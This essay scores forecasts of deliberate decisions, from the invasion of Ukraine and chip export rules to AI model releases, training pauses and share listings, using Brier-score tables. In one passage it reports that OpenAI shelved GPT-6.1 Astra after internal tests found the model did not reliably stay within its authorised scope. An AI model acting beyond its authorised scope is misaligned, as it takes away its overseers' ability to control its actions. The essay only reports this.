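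Many of the tournaments' questions were about deliberate decisions. *Compromising improves forecasting* gives the example of whether a foreign military force would fire on, invade or enter Iran before September 2012. Another question was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Others were about bond yields or whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The headline scores combine both kinds of question. Öcalan stayed in prison and Kabila stayed in office, so a forecaster who expected no change would have done well on both.

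The study *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Some of the forecasts could not be fully scored until 2022. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Acquiring nuclear weapons is a deliberate choice that takes years of preparation, so specialists have more to notice than they do before a sudden attack.

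### Ukraine in 2022

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American and British governments warned of an attack while several of their allies doubted it. The warnings became more definite over time, but few included a probability.

| Date | Public statement or position |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The US national security adviser says an invasion could begin at any time, but not that Putin has decided |
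| Mid-February | British ministers call an invasion "highly likely" |
| 18 February | President Biden says he is convinced that Putin has decided to attack, and expects it within days |
| 24 February | Russia invades |

British intelligence uses "highly likely" to mean roughly 80–90%. If the ministers meant the same, their forecast had a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.04. Biden was more confident and got the timing right, but he made his statement only six days before the invasion. A forecast from December would have been more useful to anyone who needed months to prepare.

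The French and German services did worse. The head of the French armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, said in March that the Americans had been right and that his own services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to be evacuated.

Forecasting sites and betting markets also put probabilities on an invasion, but by February their forecasts were no longer independent of the official warnings, which Washington was publishing for anyone to read. If a crowd's forecast had risen from 40% to 80% after Biden's speech, the rise would mostly have shown that the crowd believed him. A fair test of the crowd's own judgement would compare its forecasts from before the warnings with what officials believed on the same dates.

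The Cipher Brief published an account by a former US intelligence officer whose corporate team warned his company in time to move staff. He says the team predicted the start of the war to within 24 hours. That is impressive, but he gives no probability and doesn't say how many other warnings the team issued.

American intelligence correctly anticipated Russia's decision to invade Ukraine but greatly overestimated its chances of success. In early February 2022 General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion. Kyiv held out, and Russian troops had withdrawn from the surrounding region by early April.

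The French correctly judged that invading Ukraine would be extremely costly, but wrongly concluded that Putin would therefore avoid it. Putin appears to have expected a quick victory, so a forecaster who foresaw Ukraine's resistance and assumed that Putin did too would have underestimated the chance of an invasion.

Averaging the scores for the two forecasts can hide which one was accurate. Suppose one official gave a 90% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine and, if it did, a 90% chance that Kyiv would fall within a month. A second official gave 20% and 30%.

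| | Russia invades | Kyiv falls, if Russia invades | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official's Brier score | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Second official's Brier score | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.365 |

With these invented numbers, the second official has the better average despite failing to foresee the invasion. An embassy deciding whether to leave needed the invasion forecast, while a government deciding whether to send weapons also needed the forecast of how the war would go. Expecting Kyiv to fall within days made it seem pointless to send weapons that would arrive later.

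### Venezuela and AI chips

Public forecasts did much worse on the American raid on Venezuela in January 2026. Shares in Nicolás Maduro's removal were trading at 6 or 7 cents beforehand, which amounted to a forecast of about 7% and gave a Brier score of 0.86.

The Ukraine forecasts benefited from a visible build-up of troops and a government that chose to publish its intelligence. Forecasters of the Venezuela raid got no such help from that government, which had the best information but was planning the raid itself.

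Forecasts of governments' decisions about AI are harder to assess, because all the forecasts in the Canadian and IARPA studies predate the first American restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, in October 2022. An episode from 2025 shows some of the difficulties. On 9 April the American press reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The same day, the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April, and in July it said the government had promised to grant the licences after all.

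Someone who trusted the first report and gave a 10% chance of restrictions by the end of April would have had a Brier score of 0.81. The officials behind the report may have been mistaken, or the decision may have changed after they spoke. A leaked government decision, like a leaked company launch date, is evidence of what was being considered and may change before the announcement.

The reversal in July also shows why wording matters in questions about export rules, which are easier to undo than invasions. "Will the United States restrict the H20 in 2025?" would have resolved Yes in April, whatever happened later. "Will the United States refuse licences for the H20 at the end of 2025?" would have depended on whether the government changed its mind. A forecaster who thinks a restriction is 60% likely, and 50% likely to be reversed by the deadline once imposed, would answer 60% to the first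 question and 30% to the second.

A single episode is weak evidence of how accurately people forecast export rules in general. It does suggest that forecasters should estimate separately whether a restriction will be imposed and whether it will last, because the affected companies have strong reasons to lobby for a reversal and the government may be using the restriction to bargain with China.

### Is surprise inevitable?

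The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about a rival is usually ambiguous, so analysts and leaders interpret it in light of what they already believe. Reforms that correct one mistake also tend to encourage another. If analysts respond to a missed attack by warning on weaker evidence, they raise more false alarms, and leaders stop listening. Betts concluded that governments should plan for surprise as well as try to prevent it.

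Bobby W. argues that analysts should explain what drives a rival, describe several ways events might develop and list signs to watch for, rather than make prediction their central aim. He borrows a comparison from a former head of analysis at the CIA, who said that analysts are good at writing scouting reports on the opposing team while policymakers want to know the final score. He also cites a 1983 review of American estimates made before major historical changes, which attributed the worst errors to forecasts of a single outcome and a "prejudice toward continuity".

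Critics of such forecasts cite the missed warnings of 1962, 1968 and 1973, but they chose those cases because the forecasts failed. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that many scholars and officials think the critics have generalised from a handful of cases, and point out that nobody can check whether this is so without systematic scores of forecasts' accuracy. The Cipher Brief article has the opposite bias, because it lists cases in which it says leaders failed to act on sound warnings, including September 11, Crimea in 2014 and the Hamas attack of October 2023. To judge how sound those warnings were, one would also have to count similar warnings of attacks that never came.

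Betts's conclusion is compatible with real forecasting skill. Suppose 200 crises look equally dangerous and ten end in an attack. A forecaster who gives every crisis a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a government which crises to watch. A better forecaster divides them into 100 crises with a 1% chance and 100 with a 9% chance, and one attack happens in the first group and nine in the second. Every attack is still unlikely beforehand, so each may come as a surprise. The Brier score improves only from 0.0475 to 0.0459, but a government could concentrate on the second group and cover nine of the ten attacks.

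The tournaments give good reason to think that forecasters can make such improvements. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, argue that selecting better forecasters, training them, combining their answers statistically and letting them use finer-grained probabilities all improve accuracy, even for events that seem unique. It is uncertain how much of the improvement applies to deliberate breaks with the past, the cases that most concern Betts and Bobby W., because an overall score can improve a great deal when forecasters get better at recognising when nothing will happen.

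Even with better scouting reports, analysts would still need to estimate probabilities. A list of warning signs is useful only if someone judges how much each sign raises the likelihood of an attack. The CIA's analysts had such a list in 1973, but they kept waiting for the next sign.

The American agencies have made little use of the methods they paid to develop. Samotin and colleagues estimate that finished intelligence reports cited the classified market about twice a year, and none of the 25 officials and analysts they interviewed knew of a report that had used forecasts from the tournament's polling method. Asked what stood in the way, 60% of them pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of any career benefit from using the forecasts, while 56% mentioned a lack of interest in numerical probabilities and 48% said people didn't know how accurate the methods were. Only 8% thought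 the tools were too hard to use.

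## How accurate forecasts of AI developers' decisions have been

There is much less evidence on how accurately people have forecast the decisions of AI developers than those of states. Most of it consists of market prices and crowd forecasts about when OpenAI would release its next model. Developers decide to hold something back less often, and those decisions attract less trading, so there are fewer forecasts of them to score.

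### GPT-5

In September 2024, traders on Manifold's market *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called* put the chance of GPT-5's release at 23% before January 2025, 43% before February and 62% before March. Their median release date was therefore about 10 February. OpenAI released the model six months after that, on 7 August.

The traders may have been closer than this suggests. On 27 February 2025, one day before the end of the period to which they had given a 62% probability, OpenAI released the model code-named Orion as GPT-4.5. Some traders had probably expected Orion to be GPT-5. If OpenAI had used that name and offered the model to ordinary subscribers, the 62% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.14 instead of 0.38. Forecasting a flagship release requires predicting both when a model will be ready and whether the company will think it good enough for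 the name.

By July 2025, OpenAI had been saying for months that GPT-5 was coming. Traders on Manifold that month gave a 24% chance of a release before August and 75% before September, which implied a 51% chance of a release in August. This forecast had an average Brier score of 0.03 across the market's six deadlines. The September 2024 forecast averaged 0.11 across its six deadlines, and its score would have been worse without two that were only weeks away, to which traders had given 2% and 5%.

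Metaculus forecasters' final predictions for GPT-5 were also close. H559's question about when it would be announced opened the day after GPT-4 came out and drew 1,229 forecasters. Their last median was 14 August 2025, a week after the actual announcement. On lbiii's question about when GPT-5 would be publicly available, the final median of 113 forecasters was 12 August.

The crowd seems to have known much less for most of the time before that. Its baseline score on the announcement question was only 7.0, not much better than the zero it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over all the allowed dates. About a quarter of the time the question was scheduled to be open came after the announcement and counted as zero, but excluding that time would raise the score only to about 9. The crowd's peer score was 59.2, so the combined forecast was much better than a typical participant's.

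Even the final forecast mistakenly put a quarter of its probability on dates up to 30 July, which had already passed without an announcement. Presumably, some people had not updated their forecasts.

### GPT-6

GPT-6 came sooner than most early forecasters expected. The Metaculus question *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) opened two weeks after GPT-5's launch. Its median forecast was 9 March 2027 in October 2025, with 16 forecasters, and 27 May 2027 in November, with 17. With so few forecasters, one newcomer or a few revisions can move the median by 11 weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, six to nine months before those median dates.

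The crowd's lower quartiles that autumn ranged from 26 September to 11 November 2026, so it gave less than a 25% chance to a release as early as the actual one. That is a poor result but weak evidence of poor calibration, since a quarter of outcomes should fall before the lower quartile of well-calibrated forecasts. The crowd was right to expect a shorter wait than the previous one. Assuming another gap of 877 days, as between GPT-4 and GPT-5, would have given a forecast of January 2028, 16 months too late.

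Traders predicted that GPT-5 would be released about six months earlier than it was. A forecaster who learned from that mistake to expect delays would have predicted GPT-6's release date less accurately.

Markets in 2026 were more accurate, but their prices moved a lot. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st* stood at 14% in March and 9% in May, and GPT-6 was not released before June. On Polymarket, the chance of a release by 30 September was 57% on 25 April, down about 20 percentage points in a week, according to Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?*, a page that tracks the market's prices. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 two days earlier, and traders may have concluded that GPT-6 was further off. If so, they were mistaken, because it arrived little more than four months later. But traders had exchanged only about $141 in the previous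 24 hours, so the price may have reflected the opinions of very few people. The chance of a release by the end of the year, tracked in Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?*, hardly moved and stood at 84%.

By July the price for a release by 30 September had recovered to about 78%. On 7 August OpenAI said that it had slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Traders did not overreact, and on 19 August Polymarket gave Astra a 59% chance of release by 15 September and 72% by 30 September, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 in *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026). On Myriad, a smaller market, traders put 39% on the week from 31 August to 6 September, when Astra was released. Spreading Polymarket's 72% evenly over the six weeks to the end of September would have given that week only 12%.

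Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* showed a much lower Polymarket price in the second half of August, a 43% chance of GPT-6 by 30 September. The 72% price was apparently for a different contract, on the release of Astra under any name. The GPT-6 contract required a model to be named GPT-6 or recognised as GPT-5's successor, and excluded models like GPT-5.5. If both prices were accurate on the same day, traders thought a released Astra had about a 60% chance of counting as GPT-6 (0.43/0.72). The model's name may have been nearly as uncertain as its release date.

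Some of these prices reflected so little trading that they were hardly forecasts. In mid-August the price implied a 21% chance of a release by 15 September, but Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* showed that only $10.64 had ever been traded, and the highest offer to buy was 20 cents below the lowest offer to sell. The 21% therefore reflected the views of one or two people rather than a broad market.

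The launch could have caused a dispute over Polymarket's GPT-6 contracts, whose rules excluded private access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports that only companies in OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity programme had access to the model at first, and that paying ChatGPT users were to get it "in the coming days". A contract that expired on 3 September might therefore have resolved No, while one for 30 September should have resolved Yes if OpenAI kept to that schedule.

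### Releases by other companies

A record of one company's launches is weak evidence about the industry. Another forecast comes from a comment on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, posted in or soon after February 2026 by an account that describes itself as three AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The account had opened a market on whether Anthropic would release "Claude 5 Opus" before October, and traders gave this a 71% chance. Claude Opus 5 was out by 24 July, when the ARC Prize Foundation published its test results for the model, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.08.

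Traders did worse on an earlier question about OpenAI's competitors. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Manifold traders, apparently that autumn, gave a 27% chance that Anthropic, Google, xAI or Meta would release something similar by the end of the year. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December but labelled it experimental, so a strict judge might not have counted it. The forecast's Brier score is 0.53 if the release counted and 0.07 if it did not.

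Forecasters who expected companies to keep their existing policies did well on Metaculus' *Will any OpenAI or Anthropic model be in the top-10 model with* (2023). The question was whether either company would have one of the ten best models with an open licence on 31 May 2024. Neither had been releasing its leading models under such a licence, and 62 forecasters put the chance at 2%. The answer was No. Nothing suggested that either company was about to change its policy, so the question tested little more than whether forecasters knew that policy.

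Scoring late prices on the Manifold list for 2026 as forecasts would also make traders look more accurate than they were, because some prices reflect news of events that have already happened. Some time after mid-June, the list showed a 99% chance that Anthropic would release Claude 5 and a 98% chance that OpenAI would introduce advertisements in ChatGPT. Both had apparently happened by then. The list's author plans to settle its questions around the start of 2027, so prices near 100% can stay on display for months after an event.

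### Training pauses

Forecasters gave low probabilities to training pauses, and through 2025 they were right. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic would announce a pause on all training runs above a certain size by the end of 2025. In October 2024, 82 forecasters put the chance at 5%. On Manifold's copy of the question, the price fell from 12% to 4%. No such announcement is known from that period.

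OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was a harder test, and a much looser contract on the Kalshi exchange covered it. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* put the contract's price at 10% in early June, and Solflare showed 13% on 8 June. Ten weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of its training. Kalshi's contract terms list the companies as sources alongside The New York Times, so OpenAI's disclosure should be enough to resolve the contract Yes. That would give the 10% forecast a Brier score of 0.81.

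That is one of the worst scores in the record, but it comes from a single event, and the price reflected very little trading ($4 in a day and about $5,000 since the contract began).

Traders may even have judged the companies correctly. The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July, which nobody could have known about in early June. To use invented numbers, if there was a 12% chance of an incident that serious before the end of the year, and an 80% chance that a company would pause after one, the probability of a pause for that reason was about 10%. In that case the forecast would be sensible, and the incident would be the surprise, not the company's decision to pause. A conditional question about what a company would do after such an incident would have separated predictions about the decision from predictions about the incident.

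Traders on an older and broader Manifold question gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause "capabilities R&D" before 2027. On the same list, traders gave a 62% chance that OpenAI would announce by 2027 that it was cooperating with competitors to reduce the dangers of a race. The pause question still has no obvious answer, because OpenAI stopped some capabilities work in August 2026 and continued the rest.

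By late September a pause was much easier to foresee, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed one in August. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт reported in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* that when OpenAI launched Astra, it said it was prepared to slow development again if it could not guarantee enough control. A forecaster who still used a base rate from before 2026 would have missed the change.

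The Kalshi contract can't be used to score forecasts of the September pause. The August pause had apparently met the contract's terms, so its price no longer depended on what companies would do next. A series of one-month contracts would have kept producing forecasts and shown whether traders raised their estimates after August, and by how much.

### A dropped pledge and a shelved model

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

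A forecaster who expected this change could still have been marked wrong, depending on how the question was worded. "Will Anthropic remove its unconditional pledge to pause?" would resolve Yes, but "Will Anthropic's policy stop mentioning any circumstances in which it would pause?" might resolve No, because the new condition still allows for a pause if Anthropic is well ahead.

Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge would also have been a poor guide to what it did next. Six months later, the company disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. A company may drop a promise because it wants to decide case by case, and then still choose to do what it had promised. Forecasters should therefore estimate separately whether a company will keep a pledge in place and whether it will act as the pledge described.

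OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company had planned to release the model in October, but that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The closest forecasting question on Manifold was whether a major technology company would announce a safety pause before 2027. It counted delayed product releases as well as halted training. OpenAI's actions in August would already have satisfied it, so it could not have provided a separate probability that GPT-6.1 would be shelved.

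The pledge and the shelved model can be counted as forecasting misses only if someone gave a probability before the event. Commentators' surprise isn't evidence of a failed forecast, since they may never have considered the question. Similarly, someone who wrote that safety promises tend to weaken under competition should get credit only if they said which promise would weaken, by when and how likely that was.

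### Share listings and announcements of AGI

Traders care far more about when companies will sell shares to the public than about pauses. Anthropic published its filing for a listing in late October 2026. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reports that the Polymarket contract on its timing had drawn $6 million by 28 October, about 1,200 times the amount traded on the Kalshi pause contract by early June. Markets provide the most information about decisions that many people want to bet on, which may not be the decisions a government or competitor most needs to foresee.

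The Manifold list gave a 94% chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026 and a 78% chance that OpenAI would. The filing makes the Anthropic forecast look well judged, but a company can still withdraw before its shares start trading if the market falls. Trading in Anthropic's shares was likely to start in November.

The Information reported, apparently in December 2025, that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing in the following year that it had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system as capable as a person. Such an announcement is partly a strategic decision, because it depends on whether the company wants to make the claim as well as on what its models can do.

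At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that "for me personally, I do think we're there". A judge would have to decide whether a president's personal opinion at a press briefing counts as an announcement by the company. A 15% forecast of such an announcement scores 0.72 if it does, and 0.02 if it doesn't and OpenAI says nothing more by the end of the year. Even someone who predicted the model's abilities perfectly would not know which score the forecast would get.

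### Governments' decisions about AI developers

In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given to an American company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that traders gave the designation a 28% chance of surviving, largely because they expected the courts to side with Anthropic. In response to the designation, traders also lowered their estimate of the chance that the company would be valued at $500 billion or more during 2026 from 90% to 76%, then raised it to 83%.

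These forecasts concern what happened after the government had acted, so they can't show whether anyone predicted the designation itself. Traders seem to have been right that it would not ruin the company, since the listing could value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion or more. The 28% is harder to assess because the courts have not made a final ruling. The designation had been in force for two months by April, when the National Security Agency was using one of Anthropic's models despite it.

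The scenario *AI 2027* makes more ambitious predictions about governments. In mid-2026 China's leaders begin to bring the country's AI research under state control. Early in 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, chooses not to release its best model to the public, and China steals a copy. Later that year an oversight committee has to choose between slowing down and racing ahead. The scenario also forecasts what AI systems will be able to do at each stage. These forecasts need to be graded separately from those about decisions, because a developer might withhold a model as described but two years late if the technology took longer.

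Two of the scenario's writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have since moved their forecasts for the arrival of the most powerful systems to around 2030, according to the AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks public forecasts about AI. That revision concerns the speed of progress, not whether they were right about how a company or a government would respond to such systems. The prediction about China was due by mid-2026, so a grader could check it now, but they would first have to decide how much state control is enough for it to count as correct.

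The index grades 56 predictions by three other forecasters, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Carl Shulman and Ajeya Cotra. Several of the predictions from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) are about governments.

One prediction was that the national security establishment would become heavily involved in AI around 2026–27. The index calls this "unambiguously confirmed" and cites Pentagon contracts with four AI companies and several agencies' involvement in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. The predicted direction was right, but "heavily involved" has no threshold and the prediction has no probability, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a failure.

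A firmer prediction is that a formal government AGI project will emerge by 2027–28 and in effect merge the leading laboratories into a national effort. The index treats this as unresolved. In April 2026 it reported little sign of a merger, because OpenAI had begun to sell its models through Amazon as well as Microsoft, and Google had committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic. Parts of the government were also pursuing conflicting policies towards Mythos.

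Aschenbrenner also expected key breakthroughs to leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months of June 2024. As of April 2026, the index listed no public evidence that anyone had stolen a complete leading model for China, though it did list a conviction for stealing trade secrets and 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models. A successful theft might stay secret for years, so a lack of public evidence at the deadline is a weak reason to mark the prediction wrong.

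The index carries a warning that its assessments are AI-assisted and that readers should check the sources. Outside graders are more independent than authors grading their own forecasts, but they can be just as lenient, and some of the index's assessments are generous. For example, it lists as confirmed a prediction that large technology companies would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, based on their combined cloud computing revenue, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

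### What the reviews of Metaculus's AI questions cover

The larger reviews of AI forecasts contain little evidence about developers' decisions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a tournament commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. The questions fell into four groups: benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the value of technology companies. None of the groups was about a particular developer's decisions.

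The results suggest that AI trends are hard to forecast even when no rival's choice is involved. The crowd did better than an even spread of probability on about 70% of the questions, but its average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers. Prieto found no sign that forecasts were less accurate when the time to resolution was longer, or more accurate when there were more forecasters, though every question had at least 25.

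A broader review by Metaculus staff in 2023 did include decisions. It covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 with numerical answers, on subjects ranging from AI capabilities to company strategies and export bans.

| | Crowd forecast | Metaculus's weighted forecast | No knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.250 |
| Numerical questions (continuous ranked probability score) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

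Compared with the baselines, the crowd reduced the error by 17% on yes-or-no questions and by 44% on numerical ones. This fits the idea that a choice between two outcomes is harder to forecast than a quantity, but the two baselines may not be equally easy to beat. The review was partly a reply to a claim that Metaculus's forecasts on AI were close to chance, and one reader pointed out that the company had an obvious interest in the answer. In the review's simulations, even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, which suggests that the score depends as much on the questions as on the forecasters.

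The review gives no separate score for questions about company strategies or export bans, and one can't be worked out from the overall average of 0.207. If 16 of the 64 yes-or-no questions were about decisions, for example, the crowd could have scored 0.30 on those, which is worse than always saying 50%, and 0.176 on the rest. It could also have scored an excellent 0.10 on the decisions and 0.243 on the rest.

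### Individual forecasts and their outcomes

Several forecasts in the table concern the same launch, so an average score isn't justified. The Metaculus forecast of GPT-6 uses the crowd's lower quartile, the date by which the crowd gave a 25% chance of release. "Open" means the outcome was not clear at the end of October 2026.

| Forecast | Source | Date of forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
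|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 before March 2025 | Manifold | September 2024 | 62% | No | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 before August 2025 | Manifold | July 2025 | 24% | No | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 before September 2025 | Manifold | July 2025 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 by 26 September 2026 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 before June 2026 | Manifold | March 2026 | 14% | No | 0.02 |
| GPT-6 by 30 September 2026 | Polymarket | April 2026 | 57% | Yes, if subscribers had access by then | 0.18 |
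| GPT-6 by 30 September 2026 | Polymarket | Late August 2026 | 43% | Yes, on the same condition | 0.32 |
| Astra by 30 September 2026 | Polymarket | 19 August 2026 | 72% | Yes | 0.08 |
| Claude 5 Opus before October 2026 | Manifold | About February 2026 | 71% | Yes | 0.08 |
| A competitor's answer to o1 by the end of 2024 | Manifold | Apparently autumn 2024 | 27% | Yes, if an experimental model counts | 0.53 |
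| OpenAI or Anthropic model among the top ten with an open licence, May 2024 | Metaculus | By February 2024 | 2% | No | 0.00 |
| Pause of all large training runs before 2026 | Metaculus | October 2024 | 5% | No known case | 0.00 |
| Any safety pause by one of four developers before 2027 | Kalshi | June 2026 | 10% | Apparently yes | 0.81 |
| OpenAI announces AGI in 2026 | Kalshi and Polymarket | Apparently December 2025 | 11–15% | Open | – |
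| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic survives | Prediction markets | March 2026 | 28% | Open | – |
| Anthropic goes public in 2026 | Manifold | After mid-June 2026 | 94% | Open | – |
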